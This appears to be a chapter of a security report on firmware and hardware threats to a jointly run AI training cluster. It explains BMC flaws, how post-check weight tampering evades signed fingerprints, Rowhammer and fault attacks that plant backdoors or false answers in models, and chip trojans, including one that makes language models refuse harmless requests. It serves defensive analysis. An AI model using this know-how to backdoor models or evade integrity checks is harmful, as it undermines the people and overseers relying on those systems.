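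HD Moore, founder of the security firm runZero, presented the most recent flaws, more than a dozen, in August 2026. According to TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026), they affect equipment from HPE, Supermicro, Avocent, Huawei, Lenovo, Dell and others. Moore found more than 86,000 BMCs with management services exposed to the public internet, and 54% of them had at least one critical vulnerability. In a scan of 126,761 BMCs inside corporate networks, nearly 29% did. Up to 75,000 of the exposed controllers still had an IPMI weakness, first catalogued in 2013, that helps attackers guess administrators' passwords.

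Some of the new flaws were in the open-source OpenBMC and in versions of it from Nvidia and the Chinese manufacturer H3C. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) describes flaws in OpenBMC that let an attacker bypass the login and then gain greater control. The same project found a flaw in Lenovo's XCC2 management firmware that gives an attacker full control of the BMC, but that flaw already had a CVE number from 2024 (todb, 2026, *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story*).

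Moore's scans covered servers of all kinds, and a joint project would presumably keep its BMCs off the public internet, so the figures are weak evidence of how exposed its cluster would be to outsiders. They do show that BMC firmware commonly goes years without a fix. A hostile maintainer might not need to plant anything, because it could leave a known flaw unpatched and blame a slow update schedule.

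### Implants, and a disputed story

These flaws look like accidents, but attackers have also put malicious software into firmware. In December 2021 the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz reported iLOBleed, an implant in the firmware of HPE's iLO controllers that attackers had used to wipe servers' disks repeatedly. The implant also blocked firmware updates while reporting that they had succeeded and displaying the new version number. Infected controllers could be recognized because they still showed the old login page, which HPE had redesigned in later versions, though a better forgery would have copied the new design. iLOBleed was nearly as persistent as Thompson's compiler, since the usual way to clean the controller left the implant in place.

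At least one state-level attacker also had working firmware implants more than a decade ago. In December 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published a catalogue of surveillance tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), mostly dating from 2008 and 2009. It listed implants for the boot firmware of Dell and HP servers, and for the firmware of hard drives from Western Digital, Seagate, Maxtor and Samsung. The catalogue doesn't prove that anyone used these tools, but in February 2015 the Russian security firm Kaspersky reported finding software for rewriting hard drive firmware among the tools of a group it called Equation, which many researchers link to the NSA.

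The best-known claim about server hardware has much weaker support. In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to Supermicro boards during manufacture in China. The chips reportedly gave the attackers access through the BMC and reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies' denials. An outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware on the boards it tested.

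Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer one in February 2021, which Supermicro also rejected. Nobody has publicly produced an affected board, so the story remains unconfirmed. The method it describes is technically possible, but that is not evidence that anyone used it. The affair is still relevant to a joint project, since years of denials and investigations did not settle a suspicion about one supplier's boards, partly because nobody can prove that no board anywhere contains an extra chip.

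### Changing a model after it has passed its checks

In October 2026, Eclypsium published a demonstration that ties these weaknesses to a model's behaviour. It did the work in partnership with Nvidia (Garland, 2026, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*). Eclypsium sells monitoring for accelerators, servers and BMCs, so it profits when customers worry about firmware. It also has a tie to Nvidia, whose programme for start-ups it joined in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025).

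The demonstration exploited the time between checking a model and using it. Developers can protect a model's files by signing a list of the files' fingerprints, as NVIDIA does for the models it distributes. The server checks the signature, then copies the weights into memory. The model's answers then depend on that copy, which the signature doesn't protect. Eclypsium's report, as quoted in International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026), calls this an "integrity gap". The gap also covers system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model.

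Eclypsium remotely altered model weights after they had been loaded. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that one altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate medical help. The attack took less than a minute, and users had no sign that anything was wrong.

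The attacker must first control a DPU or a BMC, and certain protections must be switched off, according to the Turkish journalist Kalaycı (2026) in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*. An attacker who controls the DPU can then read and change code and data in the server's memory. Eclypsium used an Nvidia platform but said the problem was not specific to Nvidia. Two independent hardware experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. Eclypsium also briefed the NSA and CISA.

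According to 何, Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block this route. The usual protection is a hardware unit that limits which parts of memory each device may reach. Eclypsium answered that such controls work only if operators configure and use them properly. Both points can be true. Nvidia's reply is fairly reassuring for an ordinary company, because an outsider would have to take over a DPU or BMC and also find the protection off. In the joint cluster, though, the server member controls both devices and chooses the settings.

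The proposed remedies fall short for the same reason:

- The operator can turn on the memory protections. The partners then need evidence that they are on and stay on.
- Nvidia announced a monitoring platform called Sentry the same month. According to NVIDIA (2026), it watches AI agents and contains threats from an isolated layer of hardware. Nvidia presents it with its BlueField chips, which are DPUs, so whoever controls the DPU might be able to interfere with it.
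- Eclypsium recommends scanning the hardware after each job and cleaning it automatically. This could find firmware that an attacker has altered, but an attacker who changed only the weights in memory could restore them before the scan.

Operators could also periodically recompute the fingerprint of the weights in memory. This would work for a finished model in use, as long as the attacker couldn't tamper with the program doing the check. It would not work during training, because legitimate updates change the weights at every step, so there is no fixed fingerprint to compare against. The next saved copy of the model would also include any tampering.

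Eclypsium's result weakens one of the obstacles described earlier, that firmware handles only numbers and cannot identify which ones to change. An attacker with a copy of the model can work out the changes on another computer, so the compromised device only has to write them into memory. In a joint project, every member may have such a copy. However, the demonstration changed the answers to two questions, which is much easier than making a model write insecure code for one government and nobody else. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that Eclypsium also described biasing a model towards insecure code, but as a possible scenario rather than one of its two reported results.

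### How secure boot and attestation work

Secure boot is the main defence against altered firmware. It works as a chain of checks:

1. The manufacturer calculates a fingerprint of the firmware and signs it with a private key.
2. During production, the manufacturer stores the matching public key permanently in the chip, together with a short startup program that nobody can change later.
3. When the device powers up, the startup program recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature. If the check fails, the device does not run the firmware.
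4. The firmware checks the next program in the same way, and the chain continues up to the operating system.

Secure boot protects a machine, but it gives somebody in another country no evidence about what the machine has loaded. Attestation is meant to supply that evidence, in the form of a signed report. Before each program starts, the device adds the program's fingerprint to a running record m:

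m_new = H(m_old, H(next program))

Here H is the fingerprint function. The record m starts from a fixed value at power-up, and software can add to it but can't set it to an arbitrary value. Changing any program in the sequence changes the final value of m.

The checker then sends the device a fresh random number. The device signs m and the random number together, using a private key stored inside it, and sends back the result. The random number lets the checker confirm that the report is not a replay of an old one. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine device. Finally, the checker compares m with the value the approved firmware should produce.

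Attestation would expose some of the tampering described above. On many servers, the attestation record shows whether Secure Boot was on. If somebody turned it off through the BMC, as Nvidia's researchers did, the partners could see the change in the next report. They could also refuse to send data to a server whose report was wrong or missing.

But Intel writes that attestation concentrates on measurements from boot or launch, and acknowledges a notable gap afterwards. It suggests filling the gap with a Linux feature that hashes files as the system uses them. That feature would not detect Eclypsium's attack, which changed a copy in memory and left the file unchanged. A vulnerable machine can also pass attestation, because official firmware with a known flaw produces exactly the expected value.

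The keys need protection as well. In July 2024, Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models relied on a test key from AMI for Secure Boot. The key's label included the words "DO NOT TRUST", and its private half had leaked. Anyone with the private half could sign software that those computers would accept.

People with physical access to a server can sometimes defeat attestation. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, forged attestation reports on an Intel platform with a small, cheap device that takes minutes to install. The server member's technicians open servers every day, so its partners would need cameras, seals or their own staff on site before they could rely on a report.

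### What the three members learn from a valid report

If nobody has interfered physically and every report matches its expected value, the conclusions each member can draw depend on who signed the firmware.

| Firmware | Who signs it | What a valid report shows |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Design member | The server member has not replaced it |
| BMC and boot firmware | Server member | The machine started with the server member's official version |
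| Drives | Outside supplier | The server member has not replaced the supplier's version |

Attestation benefits the design member most, because it shows whether the servers still load the accelerator firmware that member wrote. A valid attestation report also helps clear the server member of suspicion.

The foundry member learns much less. If the design member had hidden a function in the accelerator's firmware, it would have signed the function with the rest and published the matching expected value. A valid report shows that the firmware is what the manufacturer signed, which does not help a member who distrusts the manufacturer. The design member has the same problem with the BMC, because the server member signs the BMC's firmware.

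Attestation becomes more useful if the members first agree on what the firmware should contain. Inspectors could read the firmware's source in confidence, as they might for closed compilers, then rebuild it and calculate the value the device should report. A matching report would show that the device started with the firmware they had read. This would require reproducible builds and a new inspection for every firmware update, and manufacturers release these often.

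The members would still depend on the chip that produces the report. The foundry member made that chip, and a tampered chip could run one program and sign the fingerprint of another. Open root-of-trust chips, whose designs outsiders can read, make this part of the system less secret, but a member would still have to verify that the finished chip matches the published design.

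## Bit flips and injected faults that change a neural network

Eclypsium used a compromised device to change a model's weights in memory. Physical faults can also change them, and a program run by an ordinary user can sometimes cause these faults. Much of the research is about how few bits an attacker has to change, and in several experiments changing one bit was enough.

### What one bit can do to a weight

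Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one sign bit s, five exponent bits e and ten fraction bits f. If e and f stand for whole numbers, the value of an ordinary weight is:

w = (−1)^s · 2^(e − 15) · (1 + f/1024)

The weight 0.5 has e = 14 and f = 0. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits:

| Bit flipped | Sign, exponent, fraction | Weight |
|---|---|---|
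| None | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01110 0000000001 | about 0.5005 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01111 0000000000 | 1 |
| Top exponent bit | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |

Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes this weight by about 0.1%, which rarely affects a model's answers. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 16 to e, which multiplies the weight by 65,536 and makes it 32,768. A neuron adds up many products of weights and inputs, and the product with this weight then dominates the sum. Trained weights mostly lie between −1 and 1, so their top exponent bit is 0 and flipping it makes them much larger.

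Some models store weights as 8-bit whole numbers to save memory. A bit flip cannot move these weights outside the range −128 to 127. Attacks on these models therefore typically need more flips, according to *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026).

### How attackers cause faults

Memory chips store each bit as electric charge in a cell and arrange the cells in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. Accessing a row slightly disturbs nearby rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows so often between two refreshes that a bit flips in a neighbouring row, which the program has no permission to change.

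The attacker can't choose which memory cells are weak. *ROBBIN* (2026) cites a figure of only 0.05% of cells, in locations that differ between devices. The attacker first has to map the weak cells and then get the system to store the right part of the model in them.

Other faults disturb a calculation instead of stored data. A brief change in a chip's voltage or clock signal, or a laser aimed at the right spot, can make the chip skip an instruction. Equipment for voltage or clock faults costs under $100, according to *FooBaR* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2021). Lasers cost more and require physical access, but software can cause some voltage faults remotely. In the three-state cluster, the server member's technicians have the access that all these methods require.

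### Ruining a model with one flip

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) presented the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card. They attacked an Nvidia A6000, a workstation accelerator that uses GDDR6 graphics memory and that cloud companies also rent out. They tested four sections of its memory for about 30 hours each and found eight bits that would flip. They then ran five image classifiers with 16-bit weights on the same card and arranged for a weight to be stored where it included one of those bits.

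One flip in a top exponent bit cut the accuracy of the ResNet50 classifier from 80.3% to less than 0.1%, the score expected from random guessing among the task's 1,000 possible answers. The accuracy of the other four classifiers fell similarly. Flips in fraction bits lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The attackers didn't have to select a weight. They moved the model a random distance in memory at each attempt and needed eight attempts on average to destroy more than 99% of its accuracy.

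To do this, an attacker must be able to run programs on the victim's accelerator, and the accelerator's error correction must be off. A model's size does not protect it. In a comparison by Guo and colleagues, an earlier attack called SBFA needed only one bit flip to reduce the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, to zero on three standard tests. But the members of a joint project would notice such a collapse the first time they tested the model, and they could reload a clean copy and lose only some time.

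### Backdoors, from 84 flips to one

A backdoor is harder to plant because the model must still work normally without the trigger. *TBT* (2019) introduced the Targeted Bit Trojan, which it describes as the first backdoor planted in a finished model by changing a small number of weights. In a test on a ten-class ResNet-18 image classifier, flipping 84 of its 88 million bits made it assign 92% of test images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class.

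Finding 84 weak cells in the right places is very difficult. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) judged that earlier attacks, simulated only in software, were often unrealistic for reasons like this. They designed a backdoor around the limits of real memory and carried out the first complete attack on actual hardware.

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, got the number down to one by reversing the usual order. Many earlier attackers chose a trigger and then searched for bits that would make it work. Li and colleagues first choose a bit that roughly doubles one weight in the model's last layer, for example from 0.75 to 1.5. They then calculate a faint image pattern that makes the neuron feeding this weight respond very strongly. With the example figures from their paper, the flipped weight contributes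 the following to the score of the attacker's class:

ordinary image: 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15

image with the trigger: 10 × 1.5 = 15

The same neuron also feeds the other classes, but through smaller weights, so the attacker's class scores highest. Across four image classifiers with 32-bit weights, the trigger worked 99.6% of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.06%. The attacker needs a copy of the weights, a few ordinary images and a program running on the same machine. Li and colleagues produced the flips in the main memory of two desktop computers. In a companion paper, *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, Li, Luo and Zeng (2025) achieved a 98.9% success rate with one-flip backdoors in models with compressed weights.

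Hammering a row can also flip bits that the attacker did not want to change. *ROBBIN* criticises earlier attacks for not accounting for every flip a given device produces. Its method, which designs the backdoor around all of those flips, was adopted by Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) in *BridgeHammer*. They attacked three classifiers in two number formats each, on an Intel desktop processor whose built-in GPU shares the computer's main memory.

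The attacks used between 70 and 1,701 flips. The triggers worked 88.9% of the time on average, while average accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.4% to 86.3%. The attacker also had to pause the victim's program twice, at precise moments. These attacks were less effective than the one-flip attack, but their results may better reflect what Rowhammer does on real memory because they include the unwanted flips.

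### Changing what a language model answers

Guo and colleagues tried to make language models give chosen false answers when asked who the first president of the United States was and what the highest mountain is. As they searched for bits to flip, they measured the effect on other tasks so that the models would otherwise keep working.

| Model | Flips needed | Score on trivia questions after the attack |
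|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 or 4 | 48–52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 | 51–52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 or 14 | 36–37% |

The ranges cover 8-bit and 16-bit versions of each model. For Qwen3-8B, the false answers were William Henry Harrison, the ninth president, and Mount Chimborazo. When the researchers used names unrelated to the questions, "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon", they needed 32 flips rather than 4. The attack is therefore much easier when the model already gives the false answer some probability.

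This attack had considerable side effects. It left the 8-bit Llama model scoring 36% on the trivia questions, compared with 61% after a cruder attack with 50 flips. Members who knew the clean model's score would probably notice the drop.

The attacker again needs the weights and access to the machine running the model. Guo and colleagues searched for the bits to flip on data-centre accelerators, but tested Rowhammer on old desktop hardware with 8 GB of memory. The 16-bit version of Qwen3-8B needs about 16 GB, so they presumably showed only that such flips are possible and did not run the whole attack on that model.

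### Altering the code and leaving the weights alone

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Rowhammer on the same type of accelerator, the A6000, to get much wider access. An accelerator's memory holds tables that record which parts of it each program may use. Flipping a bit in these tables let the attackers' program edit its own permissions and then read or change anything in the accelerator's memory.

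Researchers changed a compute kernel from cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed-source matrix library, without altering the model's weights. They removed a single branch, an instruction that decides which part of the program runs next. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while running times changed by less than 7%. The library contained 5,436 candidate branches, and 1,000 random attempts found no suitable one, but a systematic search took less than two hours.

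Checking the weights would not detect this attack. The fault is in the kernel, the program that multiplies the weights, so the weights on disk and in memory would still match their fingerprints. Users can't easily fingerprint the kernels instead, because they normally can't read them in an accelerator's memory. The experiment only ruined the models. An attacker with the same access could write a subtler kernel, but the researchers did not demonstrate one.

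GPUBreach also took full control of the server from the accelerator, even though the hardware unit that restricts devices' access to main memory was on. The accelerator wrote only to areas it was allowed to use, and Nvidia's driver trusted the data there. This weakens Nvidia's reply to Eclypsium that strong memory-access protections block such attacks, although Eclypsium's attack started from a DPU or BMC rather than an accelerator.

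Attackers can also target a language model's key-value cache, which stores intermediate results about the text so far while the model writes an answer. In *CacheTrap*, Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2025) found that flipping one bit in this cache could make five open language models give an output the attacker had chosen, with nearly 100% success. The flip itself is the trigger, so neither the prompt nor the weights contain anything unusual. The attacker needs to know only the model's architecture and can find the right position using a public model of the same design. But the researchers simulated the flip in software, and a real attacker would have to flip the bit at the right moment for each answer.

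### Faults during training

All these attacks act on a finished model in one machine's memory, whereas faults injected during training could affect every copy of the model. Breier and colleagues simulated a training-time attack on two small networks that classify handwritten digits. For half of the training images of one chosen digit, the fault forced a group of neurons to output zero, so the network learned to associate those zero outputs with the digit.

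After training, the attackers solved equations to find images that made the same neurons output zero. The network then classified these images as the chosen digit, with no further fault. The attack worked between 60% and 100% of the time with as few as 25 neurons, and accuracy on ordinary images was about the same as a clean network's. The attack images looked like noisy pictures of icons, so a person might notice them. Retraining the network without faults would remove the backdoor.

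An outsider would struggle to do this on a real accelerator. The dataset has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so faulting 25 neurons for half of them means

3,000 × 25 = 75,000 faults

in one pass through the data, all at moments when the chosen digit comes up. A tampered kernel could do it far more easily, and Breier and colleagues acknowledge that software could plant the same backdoor.

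A later attack, DeepVenom, needs far fewer faults and flips bits in memory while a developer fine-tunes an existing model. When Li and colleagues ran it on four image classifiers for comparison, it took about 21 to 39 flips and its triggers worked about 97% of the time. They also point out that the single bit flip in their own attack would become permanent if an attacker made it near the end of training, before the developer saved the model.

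An attacker on a large run would probably also do best to wait until the end of training. Before then, the weights change at every step, so the attacker can't choose the best bits to flip in advance, and later steps may undo a small change. A flip that made a weight huge would make the error jump, and engineers would probably restore an earlier checkpoint. None of these experiments injected faults into the training of a large language model, so there is little evidence about how long such a change would last.

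### Defences and what they cost

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flip and detect two, but research on ordinary computer memory has shown that three or more flips together can go undetected. Software can compare a fingerprint of the weights with a stored value, as Wang and colleagues did just before their model started to answer questions.

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) instead runs a fixed test input through a language model after each answer and compares the resulting numbers with a stored reference, which can also reveal faults in calculations. If the numbers differ, it finds the altered weights and restores them more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model.

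| Defence | Measured or expected cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error correction on the A6000 | 6.5% of memory; 3–10% slower on AI tasks | Three or more flips together; deliberate changes by firmware |
| Fingerprint of the weights at loading | 0.2 seconds for a 24 MiB model | Later changes; altered kernels or cache |
| LM-Fix | About 1–7.7% more running time; 1.9–5% more memory for repairs | Up to 6% of single flips; kernels that misbehave only on a trigger |
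| Doing every calculation twice | About twice the computation | The same fault in both calculations |

At the speed Wang and colleagues measured, fingerprinting a 16 GB model would take about two minutes. That is acceptable when a server loads a model, but too slow to do before every answer. LM-Fix is fast enough to run before every answer, though its results come mainly from tests on random flips. An attacker who knew the test input could look for a flip that didn't change the test's result. Neither fingerprinting nor LM-Fix can check a model that is still training.

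Lin and colleagues propose storing the accelerator's permission tables away from users' data and making the driver check everything it receives from the accelerator. Newer memory designs could also count accesses to each row and refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. The members would have to rely on driver and memory suppliers to make these changes.

### Tenants and suppliers in a large cluster

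Large training clusters mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not the graphics memory in an A6000. *GPUHammer* found no flips on an A100, a data-centre accelerator with HBM. This is only mildly reassuring, because the test covered four sections of memory on one rented accelerator, and separate laboratory tests had already produced flips in an older generation of HBM. Error correction inside the A100's memory chips, which newer data-centre accelerators also have, may have hidden single flips. *GPUBreach* likewise reported no known Rowhammer attack on data-centre accelerators with HBM, but noted that an Nvidia security notice lists several recent generations as possibly affected.

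Most of these studies also assume the attacker is a tenant, someone who can run programs on a shared machine but doesn't control it. A joint project can keep strangers off its cluster, but it should also avoid running two members' jobs on the same accelerator, because one member could still attack another's job as a tenant. Giving each job a whole accelerator would block the original GPUHammer attack but not GPUBreach's takeover of the server, which worked even with a single user.

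The suppliers could change memory without Rowhammer, the server member through a DPU and the design member through the accelerator's firmware. Error correction wouldn't stop them, because the hardware would treat the change as a normal write and calculate new check bits to match. Cosmic rays and failing chips also flip bits, so even if the partners found an altered weight, they couldn't be sure that anyone had changed it on purpose.

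For a project worried about its suppliers, the most useful finding is that a few bit flips can be enough to change a model's answers. The 16-bit version of Qwen3-8B contains roughly 130 billion bits, and flipping three of them changed its answers to both questions. Malicious firmware or a hardware trojan would therefore need to store only a few bit positions to alter a known model. The project's members also couldn't rely on spot checks. If they compared a random 1% of the weights with a clean copy, they would have only about a 3% chance of finding any of three altered weights, so they would have to compare every weight.

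## Trojans built into chips

A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip's circuits during design or manufacture. Reinstalling suspect software or replacing altered model weights does not remove it.

Like other backdoors, a hardware trojan usually has a trigger and a payload. The trigger might be a rare value on a set of wires, a sequence of events or a certain amount of time in use. The payload might leak a key, give a program extra privileges or return the wrong answer to a multiplication. Some trojans have no trigger and weaken the chip all the time.

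### Where a trojan can enter

Many companies handle a chip before anyone uses it, and each has different opportunities:

| Entry point | Who could add a trojan | What the attacker has to work with |
|---|---|---|
| Design | An engineer at the design company, or an intruder | A readable description of the circuit |
| Purchased circuit blocks | The company that licenses the block | Its own block in full, but little about the rest of the chip |
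| Design software | The software's supplier | Every design that passes through the program |
| Fabrication | The foundry | The finished layout, as unlabelled shapes |
| Packaging and shipping | The packaging company or a carrier | Finished chips, which it could swap for altered copies |

Attackers can add trojans made from ordinary digital logic at almost every design stage, including through malicious design software, according to *DELTA* (2022). The design software is the closest match to Thompson's compiler, because a tampered program could add a trojan to the layout even if the designer's description of the circuit was clean. The design member of the three-state cluster buys circuit blocks and design software from outside companies, so its chips could contain a trojan without its knowledge.

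### Why factory tests miss trojans

A factory test feeds a chip a set of inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. Manufacturers choose the inputs to reveal accidental defects, such as a broken wire. A trojan isn't part of the documented circuit, so nobody chooses inputs to test it. The chip gives correct outputs until the trojan's trigger appears.

Testing everything is impossible. King, Tucek and colleagues, in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (2008), calculated that a processor with 16 registers and 80 kilobytes of cache has at least 2^655,872 internal states. Even a trigger consisting of one 64-bit number would be safe from a tester who tried a billion numbers a second:

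2⁶⁴ ÷ 1,000,000,000 per second ≈ 585 years

The attacker, who knows the number, needs only one attempt.

### Three trojans in ordinary circuits

King and colleagues built their trojan into Leon3, an open-source processor. They ran it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can rearrange after manufacture, and used a simulator for some of the attacks. Earlier hardware trojans had each carried out one fixed attack. This one added a hidden mode in which the processor ran instructions that the operating system couldn't see, so the attacker could decide later what to run.

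The instructions arrived in an unsolicited network packet. The operating system inspected the packet and discarded it, but the inspection exposed its contents to the trojan. In one attack, the login program then accepted the password "letmein" for any account. Thompson's compiler had the same effect, but this attack didn't alter any program on the disk. The trojan added 1,341 logic gates to about 1.8 million, or 0.08%. Keeping the hidden mode on slowed the computer by 13% on average, but using it only for a quick break-in caused almost no delay beyond that of the theft itself.

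*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) proposed a trojan that adds no gates. Manufacturers mix small amounts of other elements, called dopants, into silicon to make transistors work. Using the wrong type of dopant in a few places can permanently hold a transistor's output at one value without changing the wiring or the shape of the circuit.

Their main example was a random number generator based on Intel's design. The altered version drew on as few as 32 random bits, which leaves an attacker about 4.3 billion possibilities to search. Its output still passed the standard NIST tests, and the generator passed its built-in self-test. Becker and colleagues worked with circuit designs and simulations and did not manufacture a chip. Their method can only alter existing transistors, which makes it difficult to give such a trojan a complicated trigger.

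A2 has a complicated trigger and exists as a real chip. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, added it to OR1200, another open-source processor, and had the chip fabricated. Their trigger responds when one wire switches on and off many times in quick succession. A digital circuit that counted the switches would have needed 91 standard circuit cells. A2 uses a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge, and works like a leaky bucket:

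new charge = old charge + charge added by this switch − charge leaked since the last one

Charge builds up in the capacitor only when the wire switches fast enough to outpace leakage, and once the charge passes a threshold, it sets off the payload. The researchers chose a wire that signals division by zero, which ordinary programs rarely attempt. A program that repeatedly divided by zero gained full control of the processor after roughly ten switches. The capacitor then emptied within microseconds, so the trigger could be used again.

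The attack worked on all 10 chips tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and none of five ordinary programs triggered it. Yang and colleagues put the trojan's size at less than 0.08% of the chip's area. The trigger alone measures 6.4 by 2 micrometres, about 0.0006% of the 2.1-square-millimetre chip, and fits into the gaps that designers normally leave between cells.

The researchers knew what each wire did because they had laid out the chip themselves. A foundry would lack this knowledge, but the researchers argue that it could recover a circuit diagram from the layout with standard tools and then find the right wires by simulation. This seems plausible for a small processor with a public design. This would be much harder for a secret accelerator design with billions of transistors, though AI systems may make it easier.

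### A disputed backdoor, and what is known outside the laboratory

In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, an FPGA designed by the American company Actel and sold for military and industrial use. They found undocumented commands in the chip's test port and extracted the secret key that unlocked them. They wrote that anyone with the key could read a customer's design from the chip or change its security keys. Owners could not patch the problem because it was in the silicon.

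Some press reports blamed China. The security researcher Robert Graham replied that there was no evidence of this, and that the commands were probably a debugging feature, which designers often leave in their chips. Microsemi, which had bought Actel, said the chip had an internal factory-testing facility that was disabled in all shipped devices. It denied designing any feature that would bypass customers' security.

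Graham's explanation is more likely, because designers have an ordinary reason to build such functions and nothing suggested that a foundry had added one. But a debugging feature that unlocks the whole chip is as useful to an attacker as a deliberate backdoor. A joint project could avoid some of this argument by requiring the design member to declare every test function in advance. An undeclared function would then break the agreement, whatever its purpose.

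There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a foundry adding a trojan to a chip it sold. In August 2013 Becker and colleagues wrote that 'No "real" Hardware Trojan' had been found, and the extended version of their paper (2014) repeated that there were no reported cases in practice. Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *HAMLOCK*, still acknowledged a lack of widely observed incidents in neural-network accelerators. This is only moderate evidence that foundries don't add trojans. Few buyers examine a chip's circuits, because this is expensive and destroys the chip, and a government that found a trojan in its own equipment might keep it secret.

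### A dormant circuit in a machine learning accelerator

An attacker doesn't need to know anything about neural networks to design a trojan that gives them control of a processor. Designing one that changes a particular model's answers is harder, because the model usually doesn't exist when the chip is made.

*Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) avoids this difficulty by assuming that the manufacturer builds a finished model permanently into the chip. The attacker can then read all the weights from the design and choose which neurons to alter. In the paper's experiments on networks that recognise handwritten digits, altering an average of 0.03% of the neurons in one layer made the network give the attacker's answer to a chosen image. General-purpose accelerators don't have built-in weights, so this attack would not work on them.

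Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, designed a trojan that the attacker can program after the chip is in use. Their target was a commercial Xilinx accelerator, which they ran on an FPGA, and their example was a model that recognises traffic signs for a self-driving car. The attack has four stages:

1. During design or manufacture, the attacker adds a small circuit with some empty memory. It does nothing yet.
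2. After somebody has deployed a model on the accelerator, the attacker gets a copy and works out which weights to change.
3. The attacker loads the new weights into the trojan's memory.
4. Whenever the accelerator fetches the original weights, the trojan replaces them with the new ones before the calculation starts.

The accelerator receives the model in pieces, without information about what each piece is for, so the trojan identifies its target by the memory addresses the weights arrive from. The weights stored outside the chip never change, so a fingerprint of the model would still match.

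Because the trojan has little memory, the attacker needs a backdoor that changes as few weights as possible. If θ is the original set of weights and δ the changes, the problem is:

minimise the number of non-zero entries in δ, subject to

model(θ + δ, stop sign) = "stop"

model(θ + δ, stop sign with trigger) = "right of way"

Warnecke and colleagues solved this approximately by training only the last layer and penalising changes. They needed only 30 photographs of stop signs, which they took themselves, rather than the original training data. The trigger was a patch covering 6.25% of the picture.

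Before the weights were rounded to the 8-bit numbers the accelerator stores, changing seven of them was enough for the trigger to work 90% of the time. Rounding weakened the backdoor. With 30 changed weights it worked 78.15% of the time, and with up to 100 it levelled off at about 83%. The model's accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 94%, the same as the clean model's on the same accelerator. The trojan made the accelerator's circuit 0.24% larger and caused no delay.

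The paper gives the 30 changed weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters. That percentage matches the last layer alone, which has about 44,000 weights. The whole network has well over 10 million, so the 30 weights are less than 0.001% of the model.

Warnecke and colleagues did not build a separate mechanism for programming the trojan, because their experiment used an FPGA and they could load the new weights by reconfiguring it. An accelerator with fixed circuits would need such a mechanism, and the attacker would have to hide it too. The researchers argue that their design would carry over to chips such as Google's TPU because the architecture is similar, but they did not test this.

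### Trojans for language models

*HAMLOCK* splits the backdoor between the model and the chip. Amgain and colleagues edited up to three neurons in an image classifier to produce unusually high values when the trigger appeared. The edited model still gave the right answer on normal hardware. On the tampered accelerator, a small circuit detected the high values and changed the final scores. The attack always worked on three standard image datasets. However, the paper covers custom chips for small devices and excludes commercial GPUs.

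*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, November 2026) extended the method to language models. Changing one score is enough to alter a classification, but not to control a whole written answer. The researchers therefore edited the model's weights to contain the unwanted behaviour, so that only a pattern of internal values that ordinary text almost never produces would activate it. When the chip detects the trigger, it supplies this pattern once, and the model then carries out the unwanted behaviour.

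In one test, the trigger was meant to make the model refuse harmless requests:

| Model | Refusals with the trigger, normal hardware | Refusals with the trigger, tampered hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.3% | 99.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.4% | 99.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.3% | 91.5% |

The trigger can also be a word the model itself writes, so a filter that checks only users' prompts would miss it. A scanner designed to recover backdoor triggers from a model's weights found nothing, because the weights contain only half of the backdoor.

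The trojan added 10 small circuit elements to a design with about 375,000. It detects the trigger by comparing up to eight pairs of the model's internal values. Each comparison is true for about half of all inputs and only the combination is rare, so tests that look for seldom-used wires are likely to miss it. However, the design was an accelerator for a toy model with 260,000 parameters, so the results for the large models presumably come from imitating the trojan in software.

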